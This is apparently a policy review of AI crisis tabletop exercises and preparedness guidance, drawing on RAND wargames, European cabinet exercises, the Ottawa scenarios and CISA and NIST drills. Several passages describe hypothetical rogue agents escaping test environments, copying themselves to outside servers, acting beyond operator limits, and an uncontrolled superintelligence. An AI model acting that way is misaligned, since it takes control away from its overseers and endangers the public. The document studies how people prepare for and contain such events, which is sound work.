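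Findings that came up in all four sessions are safer in this respect, since they must have come up among the officials in the fourth. These include the doubts about a large-scale shutdown and the wish for a channel to Beijing. The public's reaction and the loss of communications came up in only some of the sessions, and nobody outside RAND knows which. Even when a point came up in every session, some players may have disagreed with it, and it may have come from the facilitator or a supplied course of action rather than from the officials.

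Four sessions is also a very small sample. If only half of all such groups would raise a need, it would still come up in all four sessions one time in 16, and in exactly one session one time in four. So the difference between a need that came up once and one that came up twice means almost nothing. These odds assume that RAND ran the same exercise each time, but it adjusted the scenario and the courses of action as it went along.

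The results are best read as a list of problems that informed people noticed within two hours. Some may have solutions that the participants didn't know about. A government could easily check many of them by asking the agencies concerned whether the list, plan or telephone line that seemed to be missing exists.

### A virus designed with AI

In Viral Uplift, players faced a pandemic caused by an escaped AI-generated virus while others raced to acquire similar weapons. With ten sessions and 119 players, it was played more than twice as much as Robot Insurgency.

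Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice depended on a few disputed judgements. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mostly speeds up existing weapons programmes, intelligence agencies can concentrate on governments and laboratories they already watch. But if it lets people with little training design a dangerous virus, there may be too many possible makers to watch, and restricting the AI models becomes more attractive.

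Players were also divided on that choice, with some preferring to restrict models and others to focus on particular threat actors. Restrictions affect everyone who uses a model, including researchers who want to develop vaccines, and players debated how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. They also had to judge when a rival's actions would call for escalation, and what might deter it.

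The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This resembles the no-regret responses in Robot Insurgency, because testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses can give the same warning whether a virus came from an AI-assisted weapons programme, a laboratory accident or an animal. Players also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons and expand intelligence and counterintelligence.

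According to ThinkTankWeekly, a website that summarises think-tank publications, the exercises in the report by Shenk and colleagues also suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players consistently favoured resilience, including more medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and drugs) and partnerships between government and companies. This account is secondhand, but it fits the priority players gave to early warning.

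The scenario pushed players in this direction. When they met, the virus had already escaped and other groups were already seeking weapons, so there was less left to contain. If the story had begun a month earlier, with a company asking whether to release a model that could design viruses, players might have trusted restrictions more. The ten runs show what groups want once prevention has failed, but not whether spending on surveillance would save more lives than spending on keeping the virus from being made.

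### Preparing companies and cyberdefences

Companies have much of what the Robot Insurgency players lacked. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks of very advanced AI. It draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews with practitioners and a literature review.

They suggest that smaller companies that use AI could start by making a named executive responsible for it and listing where they use it. The companies would then sort these uses by risk and write procedures that let a person override the system in important decisions. If water companies had done this before the Los Angeles attack, officials would have had somebody to call at each company and some idea of which systems to disconnect, and staff would have had instructions for taking over by hand.

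Cibralic and colleagues propose further measures for AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in high-risk settings. These organisations could maintain separate AI risk teams and formal routes for passing warnings upwards. They could also write safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Large customers, investors and insurers could make such precautions worth the expense by asking about safety before they sign a contract. For example, an insurer might charge a factory less if its workers can stop its robots by hand.

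In this framework, civil society groups such as employers, unions and community organisations could also prepare people for AI-related shocks and give them credible information about risks and benefits. That might help with the public messaging that two of the Robot Insurgency groups wanted, particularly among people who distrust the government.

Cibralic and colleagues present these as early findings. Their framework draws on interviews and published work as well as the exercises. It focuses on steps that companies and other organisations can take under existing laws and market conditions, such as drawing up an inventory of their AI systems. These steps are easier to act on than some of the NSC players' wishes, like a treaty or a new weapon.

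RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) contains questions to guide officials in choosing how to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks or limit the damage. The questions cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, military and intelligence measures, and work with private companies. This range is broader than the debate in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, much of which was about the military response to China. A government that isn't sure enough of the attacker's identity to use force may still be able to freeze a suspicious payment or ask a cloud company to close an account.

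Hodgson and colleagues recommend giving the government more AI expertise and better access to AI, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and using AI responsibly in cyberdefence. The Robot Insurgency players had asked for much the same. Hodgson and colleagues also want policymakers to keep wargaming such attacks.

They wrote in November 2025, when the capabilities of AI attackers and the timing of the threat were uncertain. An earlier RAND study had found that people attempting offensive cyber tasks generally struggled even with AI assistance, and almost never succeeded at the harder ones. But by April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had compared AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* and found that AI now made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

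This makes attribution harder. Investigators can sometimes narrow down the suspects by asking who was capable of an attack, but that helps less as more people become capable. Anyone running Robot Insurgency today should consider adding an amateur with a powerful agent to the list of suspects. Players would then have to ask whether someone had started the attack on purpose and lost control of it, in which case arresting that person wouldn't stop the agents.

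### Which gaps recur

Some needs came up in several kinds of emergency, while others depended on the scenario. For example, Predd and colleagues report that players in Two Moonshots, where the crisis is a race to AGI, also wanted the government to assess technical claims quickly and to have a framework for working with AI companies. In the European exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

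| Gap | Robot Insurgency | Other exercises and studies | How far it depends on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick technical analysis of AI systems | Yes | Two Moonshots; recommendations by Hodgson and colleagues | Recurs |
| Working arrangements with AI companies | Yes | Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, European exercises | Recurs |
| Resilience | Backup systems, in all four sessions | Medical countermeasures in Viral Uplift; infrastructure in Hodgson and colleagues | Recurs, but each emergency needs different equipment |
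| Fast international cooperation | All four sessions | European exercises | Recurs where the threat crosses borders |
| Attribution | All four sessions | – | Needs an unknown attacker |
| Targeted shutdown of machines | All four sessions | – | Needs an attack through machines |
| Ways to fight or talk to a rogue AI | Yes; fighting it in all four sessions | – | Needs loss of control |
| Secure communications | One session | – | Needs an attacker inside the networks |
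| Biological surveillance | No | Top priority in Viral Uplift | Needs a biological threat |

The same gaps recur across these exercises, but most of the exercises come from RAND, which makes the repetition weaker evidence. Gregory Smith helped write the reports on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots, which all use the same format. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers listened specifically for missing capabilities and playbooks, so they were likely to find some. The European exercises included officials from other countries, but RAND Europe helped run them. The same findings from an organisation with a different method would be stronger evidence.

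*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) instead rates response capabilities on paper against a range of scenarios. It has rated 13 of 65 capabilities so far. A capability counts as indispensable in a scenario if it applies there, has no substitute and would be at least partly effective. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 are indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them could not respond successfully. None of the 13 is indispensable in a scenario about winning the race to AGI.

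The ratings are also a reason not to judge a need by how often it recurs. Nine of the 13 capabilities are useful in global catastrophes that don't threaten humanity's existence. Only the existential scenarios call for the other four, which concern containing an AI's computing power, the models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on, and none of the biological scenarios do. Existing institutions can partly handle biological and cyber threats, but responding to loss of control depends more heavily on capabilities that a government can't improvise.

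These judgements are about invented scenarios, and the remaining 52 capabilities could lead to different conclusions. But they suggest that governments face a difficult choice about what to fund. Funding only the needs that recur would give a government good value across many emergencies, but could leave it unable to contain a rogue AI. Preparing for containment as well might mean spending a great deal on equipment and agreements it never uses. The choice depends largely on how likely loss of control is, and these exercises can't be used to estimate that.

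Exercises can help answer the narrower question of whether the capabilities players ask for would change what they do. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with a government that has already invested in protecting infrastructure. They may also give players draft playbooks to criticise. The results would be most informative if RAND gave the new capability to some groups and withheld it from others with a similar mix of officials and analysts. If groups with and without it chose the same response to the Los Angeles attack, there would be less reason to make attribution the top priority.

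## What did European and Canadian officials find in their exercises?

In Robot Insurgency, players began without knowing who was attacking them. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a different problem: criminals were using an AI model that the officials' own government had backed and funded. Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 officials in each country play cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60, compared with 17 officials in the sessions that Smith and colleagues ran.

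The Canadian exercise was broader and less structured. About 30 people met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 to discuss five possible futures of AI, most of them far more extreme than a crime wave. Participants in both exercises still asked for agreed triggers, better information about what AI can do and more international cooperation.

### A model the state had paid for

In the first turn, the government could at least work through the developer of FlowGPT, the fictional model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block criminals' accounts, make the model refuse more requests or withdraw it. A government that funds the developer can press it to take these steps.

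Pressing the company hard was politically difficult, though, because ministers would have to admit that they had failed to govern a company they had publicly supported, and would damage what the country regarded as a strategic asset. But Shamir and colleagues also see public funding and procurement as ways to get more information out of developers. A government has the most leverage before it pays, when it can still add conditions such as a duty to report misuse within a day. Once it has built an industrial strategy around the company, a threat to withdraw support is less believable.

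In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor appeared with few safeguards. Criminals could run it on their own or rented machines, where its developer could neither see them nor cut them off, and could retrain it to remove any safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would now mostly hurt its legitimate users, since criminals could switch to the competitor without losing any capability. A cabinet that had already acted against its national champion would have suffered political damage for little benefit.

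Police could still arrest the criminals, and cloud companies could close the accounts of customers who used the model for attacks, but these measures work against one attacker at a time. The organisers wrote the competitor into the scenario, so the sessions don't show how likely such a release is. They suggest that a plan that depends on a developer's cooperation may work only until somebody publishes an equally capable model.

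Europe may not have a FlowGPT of its own for some time. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies six to 12 months behind the frontier and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%. If criminals used an American model instead, ministers wouldn't have to act against a company they had funded, but they would have less influence over the model's developer.

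The scenario could become more realistic if Europe follows current advice. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges the EU to depend less on American frontier models, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites the steady growth of the French company Mistral in support of the political case for European alternatives. A government that backs such a company should decide beforehand what it would do if criminals started using the company's model.

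### When does a wave of attacks become a crisis?

In all three countries, players debated when AI-enabled attacks go from a routine operational problem to a national crisis. They had no agreed answer, and Shamir and colleagues found that the debate took up time the players could have spent responding.

The question is hard partly because attackers routinely use AI, so a rule that declared a crisis whenever AI played a part in an attack would apply nearly all the time. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, and that it matters more how much capability AI adds and what effects it has. The Forum also finds too little evidence of how people misuse AI, partly because each group sees only part of what happens. A developer may notice suspicious requests without learning whether anyone acted on the answers, while a hospital may know that its system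 is broken without knowing which model helped to break it.

A government could count serious attacks instead. Suppose a country averages 20 a month, each independent of the others, and declares a crisis in any month with 30 or more. It would raise a false alarm about once every four years. If AI then pushed the average up to 30 a month, the government would have a roughly even chance of noticing in the first month. With a threshold of 40, false alarms would almost disappear, but the chance of noticing in the first month would drop to about 5%. In practice, one gang may hit many victims through the same flaw, so attacks come in clusters and false alarms would be more common.

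Damage is a firmer basis for a threshold. If a crisis is defined as beginning once attacks have closed the emergency wards of five hospitals, ministers can hardly dispute that it has begun. But they would start responding only after patients had been harmed.

Participants in Ottawa wanted triggers that work earlier. CIGI reports that they called for international monitoring of what AI systems can do, with concrete measures and a response prepared for each trigger. For example, if tests showed that a new model could break into a typical hospital network without help, hospitals might get extra protection before criminals got the model. Such a trigger would work only if someone could test the model properly, and it would sometimes go off for a model that nobody ends up misusing.

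How much risk to accept is a political decision that better measurement would not settle. In their report for CIGI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate that decision from scientists' estimates of a system's benefits and risks. They are writing about whether to permit new AI systems, but the distinction also applies in a crisis. Engineers can estimate how many hospitals an attack will close, but a cabinet has to decide how many closures justify taking FlowGPT offline.

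Crossing a threshold should also trigger specific actions. If it only changes the official description of events, the cabinet still has to work out who meets, who calls the developer and which systems get help first. A threshold can also do harm if officials wait for the agreed number while an unfamiliar kind of attack spreads. A sensible rule would require the government to respond above the threshold and still allow it to respond below.

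The time players lost during the exercise is fairly good evidence of a problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what was missing. There is less evidence that setting a threshold in advance would solve it. Shamir and colleagues don't report any group playing with one, and a cabinet that had one might have spent the same time arguing about whether the attacks had crossed it.

### What the players could not check

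The players had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. A developer has reasons to play down the danger, since its income and standing with the government depend on the model. Players could overreact or underreact without knowing which. They wanted the government to have its own technical experts and regular channels for developers to share information.

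The scenario gave them no independent assessment, so their request for one is unsurprising. But evidence from outside the exercise suggests the difficulty is real, at least in Germany. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argues that the federal government does not know enough about what frontier models can do and what effects they have. Bitkom was arguing for a national institute, so it had a reason to stress this gap.

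Germany has since moved to fill that gap. Its National Security Council announced an AI Security Institute, according to Grimm's *Getting frontier access*. France was already a founding member of an international network of such institutes in 2024, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA's list doesn't include a Dutch institute, though the EU was a founding member too.

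But an institute can't evaluate a model it has no access to. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* describes how Europe was left out of the group given access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find exploitable software flaws on its own. Companies can cite European regulation as a reason to withhold access, and Washington can cite national security. The UK, by contrast, had designed its institute to test models in practice. For the German or Dutch government, an agreement on access may therefore matter as much as hiring experts.

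The players also lacked a baseline, because national agencies had not surveyed how vulnerable essential services and government networks were to attackers using AI. Without one, the cabinet couldn't decide what to protect first. Players proposed protections ranging from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access would have stopped helping once the open-weight competitor appeared. Simulated attacks would be useful in both turns, and if agencies ran them before a crisis, they would provide part of the missing baseline.

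A baseline would also help with public communication. Players found specific, practical information for the people most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. A hospital's IT department can act on the name of the product that attackers are exploiting, but can do very little with a warning that AI attacks are rising. To send that name to the right hospitals, a government has to know which ones use the product.

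These three countries differ in ways that could affect a real response. France, for instance, has Mistral. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) also records that the French cyber agency had already run a crisis exercise on AI and cybersecurity on 11 February 2025. But one session per country isn't enough to compare them. If the French officials had been quicker to call a crisis than the Dutch, the reason might have been French institutions or one forceful participant. The sessions can show that the same problems came up in three different governments, although all three groups played the same scenario and the organisers wrote the summary.

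The organisers based their scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Canada and all three European countries, nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, so the threat rests on more than the judgement of RAND Europe and its partners. However, the report and the exercises aren't fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, works at Mila, which helped to develop the exercises.

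### Cooperation that came too late

Both FlowGPT and its competitor crossed borders, so no government could manage them alone. Players tried to negotiate with other states during the crisis and found it too slow. They wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

They also debated whether a government should share what it knew about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Details of a software flaw help defenders fix it, but they also help attackers who haven't found it yet. Sharing with a small group protects secrets better but leaves out countries whose networks the criminals may be using. Governments could settle part of this in advance by deciding who should get each type of information. For example, they could send repair instructions to everyone but reveal intelligence sources only to allies.

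Europe already has some of what it needs to rehearse an AI emergency. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency led an exercise on large-scale cyberattacks against rail and maritime transport, with more than 5,000 participants. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that it was the first test of the EU's updated plan for cyber crises and of its Cybersecurity Reserve. A month-long EU exercise on a crisis that mixes several kinds of threat began on 19 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026).

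Much of this would help against criminals with FlowGPT, because a railway restores its signalling in the same way whether or not the attacker used AI. But restoring signals doesn't require anyone to judge what a model can do or to persuade its developer to restrict it. The players in Germany, the Netherlands and France struggled with those tasks, and governments could add them to the large exercises they already hold.

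Players also saw the crisis as a chance to make lasting improvements, because it brought money, attention and political will. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on international agreements may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, it would be best for diplomats to draft agreements before countries are willing to sign them, because diplomats who start when the attacks begin will probably be too late for that crisis.

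### Five futures in Ottawa

Participants in the Canadian exercise looked further ahead. In groups, they discussed what the world might look like in 2030 and what governments should do about it, rather than managing a crisis turn by turn. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry, and all received a background paper beforehand. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what others said but not who said it.

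Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether one developer, a few or many lead (three). These give 30 combinations, from which they chose five. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most or all mental work.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main danger | Proposed response |
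|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved since 2026 but is in use almost everywhere | More people can misuse AI | Promote adoption, strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks but falls short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Several companies or states control superintelligences | War between them | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
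| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls the superintelligence | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent its development |

They favoured extreme scenarios because they considered them harder to handle and more neglected. They thought it highly unlikely that a superintelligence could be controlled, but included the two scenarios with a controllable one because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They left out a world that reaches AGI and advances no further because they assumed superintelligence would follow almost at once. If that assumption is wrong, governments could spend years living with AGI, a situation the groups didn't discuss.

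The main recommendation is to prepare for all of these futures now, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This is a good reason to plan, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or which measures to carry out before anyone knows which future is coming.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the measures into "no regrets" actions, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes better monitoring of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The second includes an international ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. A government would normally carry out the first group and only prepare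 the second. Because AI could advance suddenly, they suggest that a government may have to start both as soon as possible.

Some of the bets conflict. In the stall scenario, governments should remove regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI quickly, while in the precipice scenario they may need joint international limits on how much of society they automate. A government could partly reconcile the two by encouraging AI in offices and restricting it in power stations, but it would still have to guess how fast AI will improve before deciding how strict to be.

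Participants' own proposals were often more practical. They suggested a system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, and a government "AI mission office". Some wanted to designate certain AI labs as critical infrastructure so that the labs and the government could share national security information. The group that discussed a rogue superintelligence proposed networks cut off from the internet, stockpiles and non-digital backups, but many of its members doubted that planning would help against something they might not be able to imagine.

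Other parts of the discussion were specific to Canada's position. One group considered a world in which only China has superintelligence, and some of its members called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several counted on the United States as an ally if it developed superintelligence first. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested that Canada could only hope to be on good terms with Washington. That answer points to a gap in planning that an exercise written in Washington would be unlikely to reveal.

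### How many hands should hold powerful AI?

In the closing session in Ottawa, one contributor said the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people held superintelligence. The European exercises point to the opposite danger, because the government lost its leverage when a powerful model became available to everyone. CIGI's report recommends limiting the spread of systems that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but it also warns against control by a single chief executive, leader or country.

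The two positions are compatible if several institutions share control without releasing the model to the public. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest an international body whose members include rival military powers, so that each can stop the others from seizing the AI. Such a body would need the quick cooperation between governments that players in the European exercises couldn't achieve.

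It is unclear how widely participants in Ottawa shared the worry about concentration. CIGI attributes the closing remark to one person, but its overall takeaways put "particular emphasis" on distributed control. Other groups had also raised the danger of monopolies, so the emphasis may be fair. However, five of the seven group discussions were about superintelligence, and two of those were about a single country controlling it, which gave participants many chances to raise the worry. Participants could comment on a draft, but CIGI notes that the final report doesn't necessarily reflect all their views.

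## What happens when governments and AI companies rehearse together, or companies alone?

In the European exercises, officials had to rely on what the fictional developer of FlowGPT told them. A joint exercise includes real AI companies, so officials can ask them what they would notice, whom they would call and what they could switch off. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two such exercises in 2024 while preparing its AI playbook. AI companies also rehearse on their own.

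### Two exercises in 2024

More than 50 specialists attended the first exercise, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate after a security incident involving an AI system. CISA named 13 companies that took part, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other parts of the government. It did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but said other technology firms had also attended.

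Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and had helped companies work out whom to contact in government. This result is small but useful, because the worried staff in Wasil and colleagues' thought experiment had no such contact. It is also one of the few results of a tabletop exercise that is easy to check afterwards, by calling the contacts at night to see whether they answer.

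Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, hosted the second exercise, where CISA tested its draft playbook. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the second was probably larger, with around 100 people if few attended both.

CISA wanted to learn how companies would handle an incident that unfolds in several stages, and where company and government response plans needed work. But its announcements of the first exercise and of the playbook don't describe what went wrong in the exercises or what CISA changed in the draft as a result. They contain 15 statements from company representatives, all favourable. An outsider can't tell from the announcements whether the second exercise exposed faults in the draft or mostly gave companies a chance to approve it.

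### What the playbook asks of companies

CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA, and how the agency might respond. For example, if a company found that hackers had tampered with a model used by a dozen water utilities, it could tell CISA, which could then warn the utilities. Sharing is voluntary, and CISA describes only what it "may" do in return.

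In Robot Insurgency, companies held most of the information about the affected networks, and the playbook would have helped the players with that problem. It would have helped much less with the shutdown they wanted, because sharing information doesn't settle who can order a company to disconnect its machines.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping this kind of sharing separate from compulsory reports, because companies will share less information if doing so can lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum is an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

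This is plausible for a weakness that many companies share, but less convincing when a company's own mistake caused the emergency, because the company then has the most reason to stay quiet and the government most needs to know. Organisers could explore this by giving the company's players an embarrassing fact in a private inject and timing how long they take to share it. Players sitting across from officials would probably be more open than a real company consulting its lawyers, so a long delay in the exercise would be more informative than a short one.

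The exercises behind the playbook also covered only some kinds of AI emergency. A vice president of Palo Alto Networks, which took part, said the first simulated "the compromise of a critical AI system", so the AI was the target. CISA's descriptions of the two exercises don't mention an AI acting on its own. A company whose agents had escaped would have many of the same calls to make, but it would be reporting on its own product.

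### What has happened to CISA's role

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. An opinion piece in CyberScoop suggested that the agency collect feedback from participants for the next version. It also pointed out that state and local governments and businesses often encounter sophisticated attacks before federal agencies do, which is a good reason to include more of these governments and businesses in later exercises.

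It has become less clear that CISA would lead the response. In 2026 the White House set up an AI task force, which says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the group. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. If a different part of the government takes charge in a crisis, it will need the contacts CISA made at companies in 2024, and those companies will need to know to call it instead of CISA.

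CISA also said it had "missed" an opportunity to get ahead of a security incident of its own because it had not created a response plan beforehand, according to a news item that kamal (2026) reposted as *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook*. The account is secondhand and brief, so it is weak evidence of how well CISA would handle an incident at an AI company.

### What the 2025 AI Action Plan promised

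In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which contained several measures on incident response. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* describes one under which CISA would add AI risks to its general playbooks for cyber incidents, which are separate from the AI playbook for companies. Federal agencies would then revise their own plans to match. Their heads of information security would have to coordinate with the agencies' chief AI officers and privacy officials, and with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

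Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan also called for CAISI to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that incident response teams' standards, best practices and equipment would cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", which responders can take to the site of an incident.

The government has delivered at least part of this. In October 2026, nearly 15 months after the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA. It is unclear whether CISA has finished updating its general playbooks. In November 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the update as still to be done and recommended that AI companies and experts take part in it. CNAS also wanted stronger connections between the agencies and companies that would have to respond together, which CISA's exercises the year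 before had largely been meant to build.

### The drills that US agencies now recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these "super intelligence" agents and recommend that developers run drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting.

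This guidance covers the case that CISA's 2024 exercises apparently left out. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. If a hacker tricks the agent into doing the same thing, the agencies don't treat it primarily as a control incident. They explain that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions.

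In an exercise, players might not know for hours whether a hacker was directing the agent. They would need a first response that works in either case, similar to the "no-regret" measures players looked for in Robot Insurgency.

A developer could build a drill from the five stages in the guidance. The faults in the last column are invented, but a discussion alone could easily miss most of them:

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What a drill might reveal |
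|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Score incidents by severity | Two managers give the same incident different scores |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check the monitors | The alert goes to a team that has left for the night |
| Respond | Collect evidence and shut the activity down | Stopping the agent erases its logs |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Nobody has decided how much proof is enough |
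| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify the government, inform the public | The lawyers take a day to approve the first call |

The problem in the first row also affects the agencies. They ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, but list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a shared scale, one company may report an incident to the government that another would handle without reporting. A joint exercise could help by having several companies score the same invented incident and compare their answers.

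The agencies also define near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. These make good scenarios because a company's staff would find it hard to dismiss something that nearly happened there as science fiction. For example, a company that stopped an agent just before it copied itself to an outside server could rehearse what would have happened if the alert had come an hour later.

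### What companies say about their own drills

The clearest public claim comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Z.ai said it had held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It also reported having a written emergency plan, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and set contacts at government agencies.

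Z.ai said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this. Unlike a tabletop exercise, such a test requires engineers to actually replace the model. But a rollback works only on copies that the company runs, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had copied itself to rented servers. Twelve hours may also be too long if an agent is attacking other networks.

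OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, with staff on call and fixed thresholds for escalating a problem. It had also withdrawn a model in a real case, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and the company went back to the previous version. This is better evidence than a drill that OpenAI can pull a model, although nobody was attacking the company at the time and the model wasn't resisting.

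These are the companies' own answers. A company can also prepare well for incidents without being careful in other ways. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave the company, which had no published safety framework, a D- overall.

The reviewers also found problems at the leading companies. It was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a model's deployment independently of the company's executives, and OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group. A drill could help clarify who would decide in an emergency, for example one set at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with the chief executive on a plane.

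### Preparing for the political fallout

By contrast, the planning that Curi reported in October 2026 is for a public revolt. The executives involved think the catastrophe will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. A swarm of rogue agents might escape from a company's test environment, or someone might find an unexpected way to misuse a model that is already available.

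Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI's spokesperson was more cautious, saying that teams work through a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable". The article doesn't give the number of exercises or players, so how much rehearsing is going on is unclear.

The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives didn't think regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Planners assumed Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected Democrats to struggle, because Congress doesn't understand the technology well, the economy depends on AI investment, and anyone can already download many open-weight models.

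Rehearsing the political fallout of an incident doesn't help to contain it. If agents escape from a test environment, engineers have to find the copies, save the logs and cut off access. They can measure a containment drill by how many hours the agents keep running. Executives who rehearse the fallout practise what to tell Congress afterwards. They may judge the exercise a success if the resulting law suits the company, whether or not that law makes another escape less likely.

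The two can also conflict. Other companies can protect their networks sooner if the developer tells them on Friday that the agents are its own. But an early admission also lets the company's critics start attacking it sooner, and executives who have spent an afternoon rehearsing how to handle blame may be more inclined to wait until they have all the facts. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that its security staff can warn others without asking the people who handle politics.

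Curi's account covers the companies' political planning, and OpenAI has separate response plans, so the account is not evidence that the companies neglect containment. Briefing Congress before a crisis is also reasonable. If Smith and colleagues are right that the US government will make much of its AI policy during crises, it is better for legislators to learn beforehand what a shutdown would involve. But in a private briefing, they learn this from companies that the resulting law would regulate. In the CSIS exercise, members of Congress could also practise making decisions.

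### Sharing information outside the exercises

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Members may use what they learn to improve their incident response plans, so one company could rehearse an attack that another has already seen.

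The arrangement leaves out many of those who would need to act in an emergency. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Two days after publishing its brief, it said at a NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are not members, so a crisis involving one of their models could start outside the network.

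The Frontier Model Forum's brief states that organisations with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing relationships are better placed to respond, but it gives no data. None of the issue briefs listed on the Forum's *Publications* page for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 is about an exercise. The Forum's members already have a secure channel and a legal agreement, so a joint drill would be a fairly small step. In finance, the G7 is further along with its cyber exercises.

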